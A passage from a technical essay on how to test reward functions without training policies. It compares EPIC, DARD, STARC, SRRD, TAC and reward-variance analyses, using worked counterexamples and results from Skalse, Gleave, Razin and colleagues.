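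The condition on K requires the test data to include, often enough, the transitions that the proxy's optimal policy would make. Data from an expert at the true task do not meet this condition when the proxy rewards something else. The direct way to find those transitions is to train a policy on the proxy, which is the step EPIC is meant to avoid.

Uniform test data avoid the problem in a finite environment, because K is then at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. Even for a grid of nine cells with five actions, that maximum is 405, so the distance would have to be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be informative. Skalse and colleagues later proved that the EPIC distance can be close to zero even for opposite rewards. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two successors to EPIC, DARD and STARC.

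### Correlating the returns of whole episodes

Correlating the returns of whole episodes is simpler. Gleave and colleagues use the name episode return correlation (ERC) for the resulting Pearson distance. Earlier papers had already used scatter plots to compare two rewards' returns. Shaping does not change the distance if all episodes start in the same state and never end, because it then changes every return by the same amount.

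With several starting states, shaping can make two unrelated rewards look almost identical. Suppose episodes start in X or Y equally often, and the agent can choose between two episodes from each. If both rewards are shaped with a potential of 10 for X and 0 for every other state, the return of every episode that starts in X falls by 10.

| Episode | Start | True return | Proxy return | Shaped true return | Shaped proxy return |
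|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| 2 | X | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before shaping, the proxy agrees with the true reward about episodes from X and disagrees about episodes from Y, so the correlation is 0. After shaping, it is 100/101, or about 0.99. With a potential of c instead of 10, the correlation is c² / (c² + 1), which tends to 1 as c grows. Shaping does not change the policies. The proxy's optimal policy still chooses episode 4 from Y, so its regret remains 0.5. If the proxy were also wrong about X, it would be the exact opposite of the true reward before shaping and its regret would be 1, but the correlation after shaping with c = 10 would still be 0.98.

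Gleave and colleagues describe the construction with the same large c at two starting states. This only works if at least one other starting state lacks c, because lowering every return by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

The construction also changes the true reward, which an attacker usually cannot do. But a true reward may already have this form. Episodes that start far from a goal tend to have low returns however well the agent acts, and a proxy can get a high correlation by giving low scores to episodes with hard starts. In RLHF the prompt is the starting state. A correlation computed over responses to many prompts could be high because the proxy scores responses to easy prompts above responses to hard ones, even if it doesn't score good responses above bad ones to the same prompt.

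Shaping can also make equivalent rewards look different. In a task where the agent moves along a line from random starting points, Gleave and colleagues measured an ERC distance of 0.56 between a reward and an equivalent shaped version of it. EPIC correctly put them less than 0.001 apart.

The remedy is to compare only episodes with the same start. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which runs from −1 to 1. TAC compares a person's ranking of episodes with the ranking by return, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs the two rankings order the same way. In the example with X and Y, the rankings agree on one of the two same-start pairs and disagree on the other, so the coefficient is 0 for any c. The paper also proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve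 such rankings exactly when the things compared have the same distribution of starting states.

Same-start comparisons do not help against Mirage, though. If no test episode goes near the mirage, every ranking is correct.

### The case for testing rewards without training policies

A policy trained on Mirage exposed the fault immediately, but one reason to use other methods is that training is slow. In the simple task on a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training the policies took over four hours, even with only three seeds.

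The other reason is that a trained policy's score depends on the optimizer as well as the reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that a good reward can look bad because of unstable training or poor settings.

A bad reward can also look good. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. A policy trained on this reward goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst option. Comparing the rewards directly could reveal the mistake before that happens.

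The AIRL rewards in the maze are a real example of rewards that can pass a test and still produce bad policies. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. A tester who looked only at the original policies would have accepted both rewards, but the rewards' EPIC distances were large on all three main sets of test data.

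For long tasks, training policies for every candidate reward may be impractical. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, learn rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and traffic control, where a single insulin episode has 5,760 steps. They compute TAC on 500 episodes with the same starting state rather than train policies on the learned rewards, because training takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal policy is intractable. They argue that TAC checks how a reward ranks all the episodes, while a trained policy only tests what the reward ranks highest. TAC does expose large failures. For one traffic objective, a language model given a detailed description of the true reward wrote a reward function that scored only 0.17.

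I think the weak point, as in the maze, is where the 500 episodes come from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took them from successive stages of a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic example of Laidlaw and colleagues, episodes from such a policy would rarely include cars parked on the on-ramp. Muslimani and colleagues warn that episodes from a narrow region can hide such errors. They took their own episodes from agents partly trained on several different rewards, which is closer to what the constant K requires.

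Some evidence suggests that these metrics help people choose rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. Participants picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners who used TAC while tuning rewards by hand got policies that succeeded more often.

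*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC in a larger test, measuring the distance between rewards written by language models and the reference rewards of 14 robot control tasks. Most were much closer to the reference than random rewards were, but the closer ones did not tend to produce better policies. The pooled rank correlations between distance and benchmark score were −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on the other. The distances were measured on transitions from competent policies, the kind of data on which Mirage looked perfect. That may not fully explain the result, because training was short and some rewards are easier to learn from than others.

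## Opposite rewards at almost zero measured distance

Mirage scores well on EPIC, the distance that removes potential shaping and then correlates two rewards, only if the test data leave out one spot in the maze. But Skalse and colleagues proved that even when the test data cover every transition, every finite environment has pairs of rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders and have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 0.

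### Why small rewards look alike

The proof builds on a problem with a simpler measure, the L2 distance. A reward function can be written as a list of numbers, one for each transition, and the L2 distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their lists. For a reward R and a small positive number e, eR and −eR rank policies in opposite orders, but the L2 distance between them is only 2e times the size of R, so it approaches zero as e does. R and 1,000R rank all policies identically but can be very far apart.

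Dividing each reward by its size solves this, because eR and −eR then become full-sized, opposite rewards. A correlation does this division automatically, so EPIC gives eR and −eR a distance of 1, the maximum. EPIC can give a near-zero distance to rewards that favor opposite policies only if they share a large component that makes no difference to any policy.

A policy's expected return depends on the reward for an action only through the average over the next states that the action leads to. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state, if these averages are the same for every state and action. For example, one reward could give 2 for heads and 0 for tails on a fair coin flip, while another gives 1 for either. The rewards could also differ on transitions that never happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. These differences don't affect which policy is better,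 but EPIC doesn't remove them.

### The construction step by step

The proof has four steps:

1. Take a reward R that makes some policies better than others, and its negative −R. The best policy for −R is the worst policy for R, so its regret is 1.
2. Multiply both rewards by a small number e. The regret is still 1.
3. Add the same large reward N to both, where N is perpendicular to R and averages 0 over the real next states of every action. The regret is still 1.
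4. Rescale both rewards to the same size. Both are now nearly equal to N, so the distance between them is nearly 0.

In a small example, an agent moves between two states, X and Y. At each step it chooses left or right, but a fair coin decides the next state regardless of its choice. The true reward and the proxy both give 1 if the coin picks X and −1 if it picks Y. The true reward also adds 0.1 for choosing left and subtracts 0.1 for choosing right, while the proxy does the reverse.

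| Action | Next state | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | X | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Left | Y | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Right | X | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Right | Y | −1.1 | −0.9 |

The first step of EPIC leaves both rewards unchanged because the average reward out of each state is 0. The products of the two columns sum to 3.96, and the squares in each column sum to 4.04, so the correlation is 0.980 and the EPIC distance is 0.0995. But the proxy's optimal policy is to always choose right. This is the worst possible policy under the true reward, so its regret is 1.

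If the preference for left or right is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the distance falls to 0.01, which is less than Mirage's 0.017 on random data, but the regret is still 1. For a preference of size e, the distance is e / √(1 + e²). The test data is close to ideal, since random behaviour makes all the transitions equally often.

Rewards on impossible transitions can also bring the measured distance close to zero. Suppose that left always leads to X, right always leads to Y, and there is no longer a coin. The true reward is 0.1 for left and −0.1 for right, and the proxy again reverses these values. On impossible transitions, such as going left and arriving in Y, both reward functions give 2 if the agent starts in X and −2 if it starts in Y.

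With γ = 0.99, the EPIC distance is still only 0.051 when the rewards are correlated only on real transitions, as Gleave and colleagues did in the maze. EPIC's first step also averages over impossible transitions, which carries the large shared numbers into the canonical rewards.

### EPIC's regret bound still holds

The coin game is consistent with the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC. Suppose the game starts in X or Y with equal probability and γ is 0.99. The best policy has an expected return of 10, and the proxy's policy has the worst possible return, −10, so its regret is 20. Each optimal policy's transitions are twice as frequent under that policy as in the test data, so the bound's coverage constant K is 2. The root-mean-square size of the true reward is about 1. The bound is then 320, which is correct but uninformative because no policy can have regret above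 20.

Shrinking e does not help. With e = 0.01 the bound falls to 32, but the gap between the best and worst policies falls to 2. The bound grows with the size of the reward, and the coin prize keeps that size near 1 even when the agent's choices barely matter. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, and argue that it measures the wrong thing. A loss of 2 is the largest possible when the best and worst policies differ by only 2.

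I think EPIC's small distance is partly defensible, because Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to compare rewards without knowing how the environment behaves. In a different game where the agent could choose the next state as well as the action, the agent would go to X under either reward, and the proxy's regret would be only 0.09. The small distance is roughly right for that game, but a developer who plans to train in the coin game needs to know how the rewards compare there.

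### What a good distance should guarantee

Skalse and colleagues define two properties for a distance between rewards. A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the proxy rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1,

true return of policy 1 − true return of policy 2 ≤ U × (range of true returns) × distance

Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small regret. EPIC is not sound. In the coin game, the loss equals the whole range, which is the gap between the best and worst policies. U would therefore have to be at least 100 for e = 0.01 and at least 1,000 for e = 0.001, and no single constant is large enough for every e.

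A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, there are two policies where the proxy rates the second at least as high as the first, but switching from the first to the second lowers the true expected return by at least L × distance × the range of that return. An extra condition covers rewards that treat all policies alike. If a distance is complete, a large value always reflects a real disagreement about policies.

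EPIC is not complete either. Suppose one reward function gives 1 if a certain action in a certain state leaves the agent where it is and 0.01 if it moves the agent, while another swaps the two numbers. If both give 0 for every other transition, both only encourage the agent to take that action in that state. They therefore rank policies identically in every environment, but their EPIC distance is above 0.

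### Two repairs

DARD, the distance proposed in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, deals with impossible transitions. It uses a model of the environment to choose the next states in the averages that remove shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a next state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term can still include impossible transitions, because S″ can follow s′ but not necessarily S′. These transitions tend to be closer to possible ones than those in EPIC's averages.

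The paper tested both distances on a task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls. One reward had correct values on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.642 under EPIC and 0 under DARD, and a policy trained on it did very well. In a robot arm task, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than one learned by regression, at 0.165 against 0.182 on random data. DARD rated the regression reward as closer, at 0.050 against 0.064. DARD's order was correct, since the regression reward's policy had a return of 82.3 and the preference reward's policy only 32.8, but a tester would hardly guess from such similar distances that one policy was so much worse.

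DARD does not remove the coin prize, because both sides of the coin are possible. STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, removes S′-redistribution completely. One version works in three steps. It first replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = average over real next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected return from state s under a fixed policy, such as acting at random. The tester uses the same policy for both rewards but calculates V separately for each. Averaging over real next states removes S′-redistribution, and the V terms remove potential shaping. STARC then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two.

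In the coin game, V is 0 everywhere and the coin prize averages out. Only the preferences for left and right remain, and they are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a STARC distance that runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, because perpendicular lists of size 1 have an L2 distance of √2 and this version halves it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three methods give these distances for the two games:

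| | Coin game, e = 0.1 | Coin game, e = 0.01 | Impossible transitions, e = 0.1 | Impossible transitions, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.0995 | 0.0100 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| DARD | 0.0995 | 0.0100 | 1 | 1 |
| STARC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret of the proxy's optimal policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues' two main theorems show that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Any other distance with both properties therefore agrees with STARC up to constant factors. To explain the geometry, they represent each policy by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the transition's reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. The lists for all policies lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the space of rewards, and any part of a reward perpendicular to that smaller space has no effect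 on the choice of policy. STARC in effect measures the angle between two rewards after removing that part. EPIC leaves much of it in, so the angle can be tiny when the two rewards share a large part of this kind.

### How often does this matter?

The construction is a worst case. To see how well the distances work on ordinary rewards, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They drew pairs of random rewards, blended the first of each pair into the second in 16 steps, and compared the first reward with each blend, for a total of 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they calculated the regret of optimizing either reward instead of the other. They then measured the correlation between regret and distance.

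| | Standard version | Best version tried |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The standard versions all use the L2 norm to measure size and distance. The best versions use whichever norms gave the highest correlation, and STARC's lead is much smaller among them. The highest correlation in the experiment was 0.876, from a method that removes only shaping but ignores impossible transitions when it measures distance. That method is not a STARC distance and is not guaranteed to be sound.

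A reward function in these environments has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, but only 96 dimensions affect the ranking of policies. EPIC ignores the 32 dimensions that come from shaping and compares the other 4,064, most of which are irrelevant. It still scores 0.778, probably because blending changes the relevant and irrelevant parts together, so two rewards that are close in the irrelevant parts are also close in the relevant ones. The opposite-reward construction deliberately breaks that link, and this experiment doesn't test the distances on rewards constructed that way.

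### The price of using STARC

Like EPIC and DARD, STARC needs the true reward for comparison, and it also depends on how the environment behaves. Samples of next states are enough to estimate the averages, so a tester doesn't need a formula for the environment. The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, but the distance can be estimated in continuous tasks too.

The estimates can be poor. In the reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, out of a maximum of 2, between two equivalent rewards, which should have a distance of 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, that estimate is 0.45, well over half of the 0.71 that two unrelated rewards should get. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the right order, so such estimates could help someone choose between rewards. But a fixed threshold strict enough to reject bad rewards would also have rejected a perfect one.

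The coin game makes estimation harder still. Suppose a tester averages over m sampled next states for each state and action, and uses the same samples for both rewards. The coin prize then adds the same error, about 1/√m, to both rewards. With e = 0.1 and one sample, the estimated distance is 0.0995, no better than EPIC's. It rises to about 0.7 with 100 samples and 0.995 with 10,000. With e = 0.01, the tester needs a hundred times as many samples for the same result. An attacker can therefore make STARC require many more samples, even though its theorems still hold.

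Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to the amount of computation V requires. A tester has to estimate it repeatedly until it settles, which can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that computation.

### When most transitions are missing from the data

Their own distance, SRRD, addresses a different problem, which is that EPIC needs rewards for many combinations of states but a dataset often contains only a few. For example, a grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 combinations of a starting cell and a next cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 different transitions. If rewards are missing, EPIC's averages are wrong and some shaping remains.

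Nyanhongo and colleagues show this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition. They add random shaping 1,000 times and calculate one canonical reward each time. This value should always be 0, and it is when the data is complete, but its standard deviation grows to 2.84 when a third of the transitions are missing and to 7.36 when 77% are.

SRRD takes next states from the transitions in the dataset and adds four more averages to the formula, which cancel shaping that would otherwise remain. If M is the largest shaping potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the leftover shaping, as a share of the largest possible canonical reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds assume that the data contain nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's normal behaviour. A method can do better than its bound, so the bounds don't prove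 that SRRD has the smallest error in every case.

In experiments on two 20 × 20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward and a shaped version of it. SRRD came closest to the correct distance of 0. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, EPIC was barely better than a plain correlation that does not remove shaping. They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24.

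These experiments examine false alarms, where equivalent rewards look different. A constructed proxy needs the opposite error, where different rewards look similar. SRRD removes only shaping, so in the coin game it gives the same distance as EPIC, 0.0995, even with complete data. Better handling of missing transitions makes a good reward less likely to fail a distance check, but the bad reward in the coin game still passes.

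### Language models

In ordinary RLHF, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends when the reward model scores the response. There is no coin and no next state to affect the score, so S′-redistribution has nothing to redistribute. But a large part of the reward can still depend only on the prompt, which no policy can influence.

Suppose both rewards add 1 to every response to an easy prompt and subtract 1 from every response to a hard prompt. For each prompt, the true reward also adds 0.1 to the good response and subtracts 0.1 from the bad one, while the proxy does the reverse. If a tester pools responses to all the prompts, the correlation is 0.980, the same as in the coin game. Subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation gives −1. The subtraction serves the same purpose as STARC's first step, and it takes little compute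 because it needs no model of an environment.

This proxy can score well on pooled correlation, but not on the usual reward model benchmarks, which compare responses to the same prompt. On those pairs, its preference accuracy is 0%. A good reward model could also have a low pooled correlation, because training on pairs of responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the average score for each prompt.

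STARC's theorems apply to a single prompt with finitely many responses, but the constant U can be enormous. Suppose the true rewards of N responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy matches them except for one response whose true reward is 0, which it scores 2. The regret is 1, but the STARC distance with the L2 norm is only about 3.5/√N. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens, so a distance threshold would have to be below about 10⁻¹¹⁷ to reject this proxy.

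A STARC distance that used the largest single difference instead of the L2 norm would be large for this proxy, but to calculate it, the tester would have to find the one bad response among all the others.

These distances also require a true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends them for offline evaluation when a dataset contains true rewards. Human preference data do not contain them, but a laboratory experiment can use a strong reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues did. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention language models only as a subject for future work, and suggest separate distances for criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning.

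## A reward that ranks every pair correctly but barely improves the policy

Every bad proxy so far ranks some worse response or policy above a better one. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues build a reward that ranks all responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the starting policy is likely to produce. Because these scores differ so little, training barely changes the policy.

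The four responses from the first section can show how this works:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Squeezed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 3 | 3 |
| B | 49.95% | 2 | 2.999 |
| C | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |

The proxy orders all six pairs correctly, so its preference accuracy is 100%. The starting policy has an average true reward of about 2.5 and could get almost 3 by answering A instead of B. But the proxy reward for A is only 0.001 higher than for B.

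Reward variance measures how spread out the scores are for one prompt and one policy. It is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, over responses drawn from that policy. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent draws. In the example, the variance is 0.254 for the true reward and 0.0065 for the proxy, and nearly all of the 0.0065 comes from the rare responses C and D. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have any variance at any accuracy.

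### From low variance to slow training

The simplest policy to analyse is a tabular one, which has a separate logit for every response. As with set B, the gradient for each logit is the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score.

With the squeezed proxy, A and B have large probabilities, but their scores are within 0.003 of the average. C and D score far below the average, but their probabilities are tiny. All four products are therefore at most 0.0015 in size. With the true reward, the products for A and B are about 0.25 in size, and the whole gradient is about 140 times longer.

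The same argument works for any number of responses. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squares of these products. Squaring a probability cannot make it larger, so the sum is at most the reward variance, and the gradient is never longer than the square root of that variance. When the variance is small, the true reward also rises slowly, because it cannot change unless the policy does.

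In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so the bound on the gradient also depends on how long the responses are and how strongly the parameters affect the logits. A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot, because low variance makes the higher derivatives small too. Their Theorem 1 assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The time until the average of any reward, including the true one, rises by γ on any prompt is then at least

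k / (8L²J²) × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is computed under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. L is the maximum response length in tokens, J is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters during that time, and k is a number below 1 that depends on γ and the KL penalty.

Multiplying every score by 0.001 divides the variance by a million, which raises this minimum time by a factor of 100. The actual slowdown can be larger. Without a KL penalty, exact-gradient training on the shrunken scores follows the same path 1,000 times more slowly. For tabular policies, the paper proves a bound with an exponent of −1/2, which also gives a factor of 1,000.

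The theorem does not predict how long any real run will take. The paper's experiments limit responses to 512 tokens, which makes 8L² about two million and the guaranteed minimum time very short. The paper acknowledges that J could also grow during training, which would weaken the bound further.

Without a KL penalty, raising the average true reward from 2.5 to 2.75 in the four-response example takes roughly 700 times as long with the squeezed proxy as with the true reward. With a penalty, more training does not fix the problem, because squeezing the scores does not shrink the penalty. At λ = 0.05, the optimal policy for the squeezed proxy answers A 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%, for an average true reward of 2.505. With the true reward and the same penalty, the optimal policy almost always answers A.

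### Slower than a reward that is almost always wrong

Theorem 2 compares a perfectly accurate reward with one that ranks nearly every pair incorrectly. For any tabular starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct the two rewards as follows.

- The accurate reward gives every response a score between 0 and 1/T, in the correct order. Its variance is at most 1/T², so the time to reach a given gain in true reward grows at least in proportion to T, and T can be as large as the designer likes.
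- The inaccurate reward gives a score of 1 to one good response. All other responses get scores close to 0, in the wrong order. Training moves quickly to the good response, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by its starting probability.

With 1,000 possible responses, there are 499,500 pairs. If the good response is the best one, the inaccurate reward correctly ranks only the 999 pairs that include it, so its accuracy is 0.2%. The inaccurate reward still raises the true reward sooner than the accurate reward does if T is large enough.

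The inaccurate reward has a big advantage here because its designer had to know a good response in advance. The time limit is also less useful for language models, which give almost any particular long text a tiny probability. If the good response starts with probability 10⁻³⁰, the theorem guarantees success only within a time of order 10³⁰.

The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracies, so an inaccurate reward can also improve the policy more slowly than an accurate one. The theorem shows that accuracy alone does not determine speed, which is no reason to prefer inaccurate rewards.

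### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, to follow instructions and tested a squeezed reward on it. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They took 41,419 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many language models, and used 80% to train reward models and the rest to train policies.

The five trained reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the starting policy. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. The squeezed reward is ArmoRM's score multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, which leaves the ranking for each prompt unchanged.

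They shifted and rescaled each reward so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that about a quarter of the overall variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is variance between prompts, which no policy can affect.

| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
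| Learned, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They trained a policy on each reward three times with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly when they trained on the squeezed reward than when they trained on less accurate learned rewards. The true reward has lower variance than all five learned reward models, and for the first couple of epochs, training on one of them raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

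The squeeze in this experiment is milder than the one in Theorem 2. If the average variance is 0.111 and half of the prompts contribute almost nothing, the untouched half must average about 0.22, close to the true reward's 0.256. The policy effectively got the true reward on half of its prompts and almost no feedback on the rest. This should slow training, but by far less than a factor of a thousand. The paper reports similar trends for other shrinking factors and shares of prompts.

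### How well variance predicts the gain

After one epoch, which covered half of the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs, had a correlation of 0.940. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B:

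| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback first | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling of scores | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance alone was a much weaker predictor in all four repeats, and in one of them on-policy accuracy did better. The combined measure remained a good predictor except in the run where the policy was first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The paper attributes this exception to that run's learned reward models being too alike, with variances between 0.685 and 0.755.

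Each correlation comes from only six rewards, the five learned ones and the squeezed one, so the usual 95% confidence intervals are wide. The interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.834, and from about −0.89 to 0.69 for the correlation of −0.283.

The five learned reward models for Pythia-2.8B also have the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so comparing them cannot reveal which of the two matters. Only the squeezed reward, a single artificial case, separates variance from accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that perfect accuracy is not enough, but only weak evidence about how much variance matters among ordinary reward models.

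Variance correlated even more strongly, at 0.982, with the gain in proxy reward, but partly because both depend on the reward's scale. If one reward spreads its scores for the same prompt twice as widely as another, the same improvement in the policy raises proxy reward twice as much.

When training continued long enough, true reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on the learned rewards than for policies trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate rewards also usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. The advantage of a less accurate reward with high variance therefore applies to short training runs, which are common in RLHF.

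High initial variance does not guarantee fast improvement either. Shang and colleagues describe a policy that stalls around a mediocre response. Almost every sample then gets the same score, so the variance falls close to zero. In their example, lowering the mediocre response's score reduces the initial variance but avoids the stall.

### The same reward model with different starting policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so which of two reward models is better can change with the starting policy. Razin and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3 with two rewards that each give 1 to a different good response and −1 to everything else. Training on either reward is fast if the starting policy often gives the response that scores 1, but can be arbitrarily slow if the policy almost never gives it, because nearly all samples then score −1. Each reward is therefore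 much better than the other for one family of starting policies and much worse for another, even though all these policies start with the same average true reward.

They also trained several language models with four public reward models. The gains in true reward for the models with about a billion parameters were as follows.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
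| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Of the four reward models, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain for Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest for the Instruct version of the same model. It also had the highest accuracy on the fixed UltraFeedback pairs, at 86.0%. A score from a fixed set of pairs is the same whichever policy a developer plans to train, so it cannot predict such a reversal.

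High variance alone isn't enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest proxy gains, up to 0.898 for Llama-3.2-1B. But its on-policy accuracy was the lowest, and its true gains were never the largest.

The reversal was less clear for models with about 3 billion parameters. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for all three, although for the Instruct model the four results differed by no more than the variation between runs.

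*RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark, adds some independent support. It found that RLHF results depended strongly on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

### The squeeze does no harm in best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.001 between A and B works as well as a gap of 1. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly, the response it scores highest among n draws is truly the best of those draws. Razin and colleagues include this short proof to show that the value of accuracy depends on the optimization method.

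A developer who tested the squeezed reward with best-of-n would therefore see the best possible results, and might wrongly conclude that it also suits reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* is consistent with this, since its accuracy scores strongly predicted reward models' best-of-n performance.

### Dividing by the spread, as GRPO does

In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, spreading the scores out by multiplying them all by the same constant did not change the trends. They suspect that the gradient estimates were mostly noise, which the multiplication also amplifies. Their optimizer, Adam, is probably another reason, because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels most of a constant factor. A single constant also can't fix a reward whose scores are too close together on only some prompts.

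Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) stretches the scores separately for each prompt. It draws a group of responses and replaces each score with

(score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, as in the version given by *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 0.001 shrinks the numerator and the standard deviation equally, so only ε prevents the factor from cancelling completely. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.0005 and ε is 0.0001, the update keeps 83% of its size. If ε is 0.000001, it keeps 99.8%.

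GRPO would also largely fix the problem in the example with four responses. In 99.2% of groups of eight, every response is A or B, and the rescaled scores match those under the true reward, apart from the effect of ε. The KL penalty would also no longer outweigh the reward. A designer could respond by shrinking the spread of the scores to far below ε. With a standard deviation of 0.0000005 and ε = 0.0001, only 0.5% of the update would remain.

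This is a prediction from the formula. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models but not with the squeezed reward. In those runs, the best reward model again depended on the starting policy, although for Llama-3.2-1B the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

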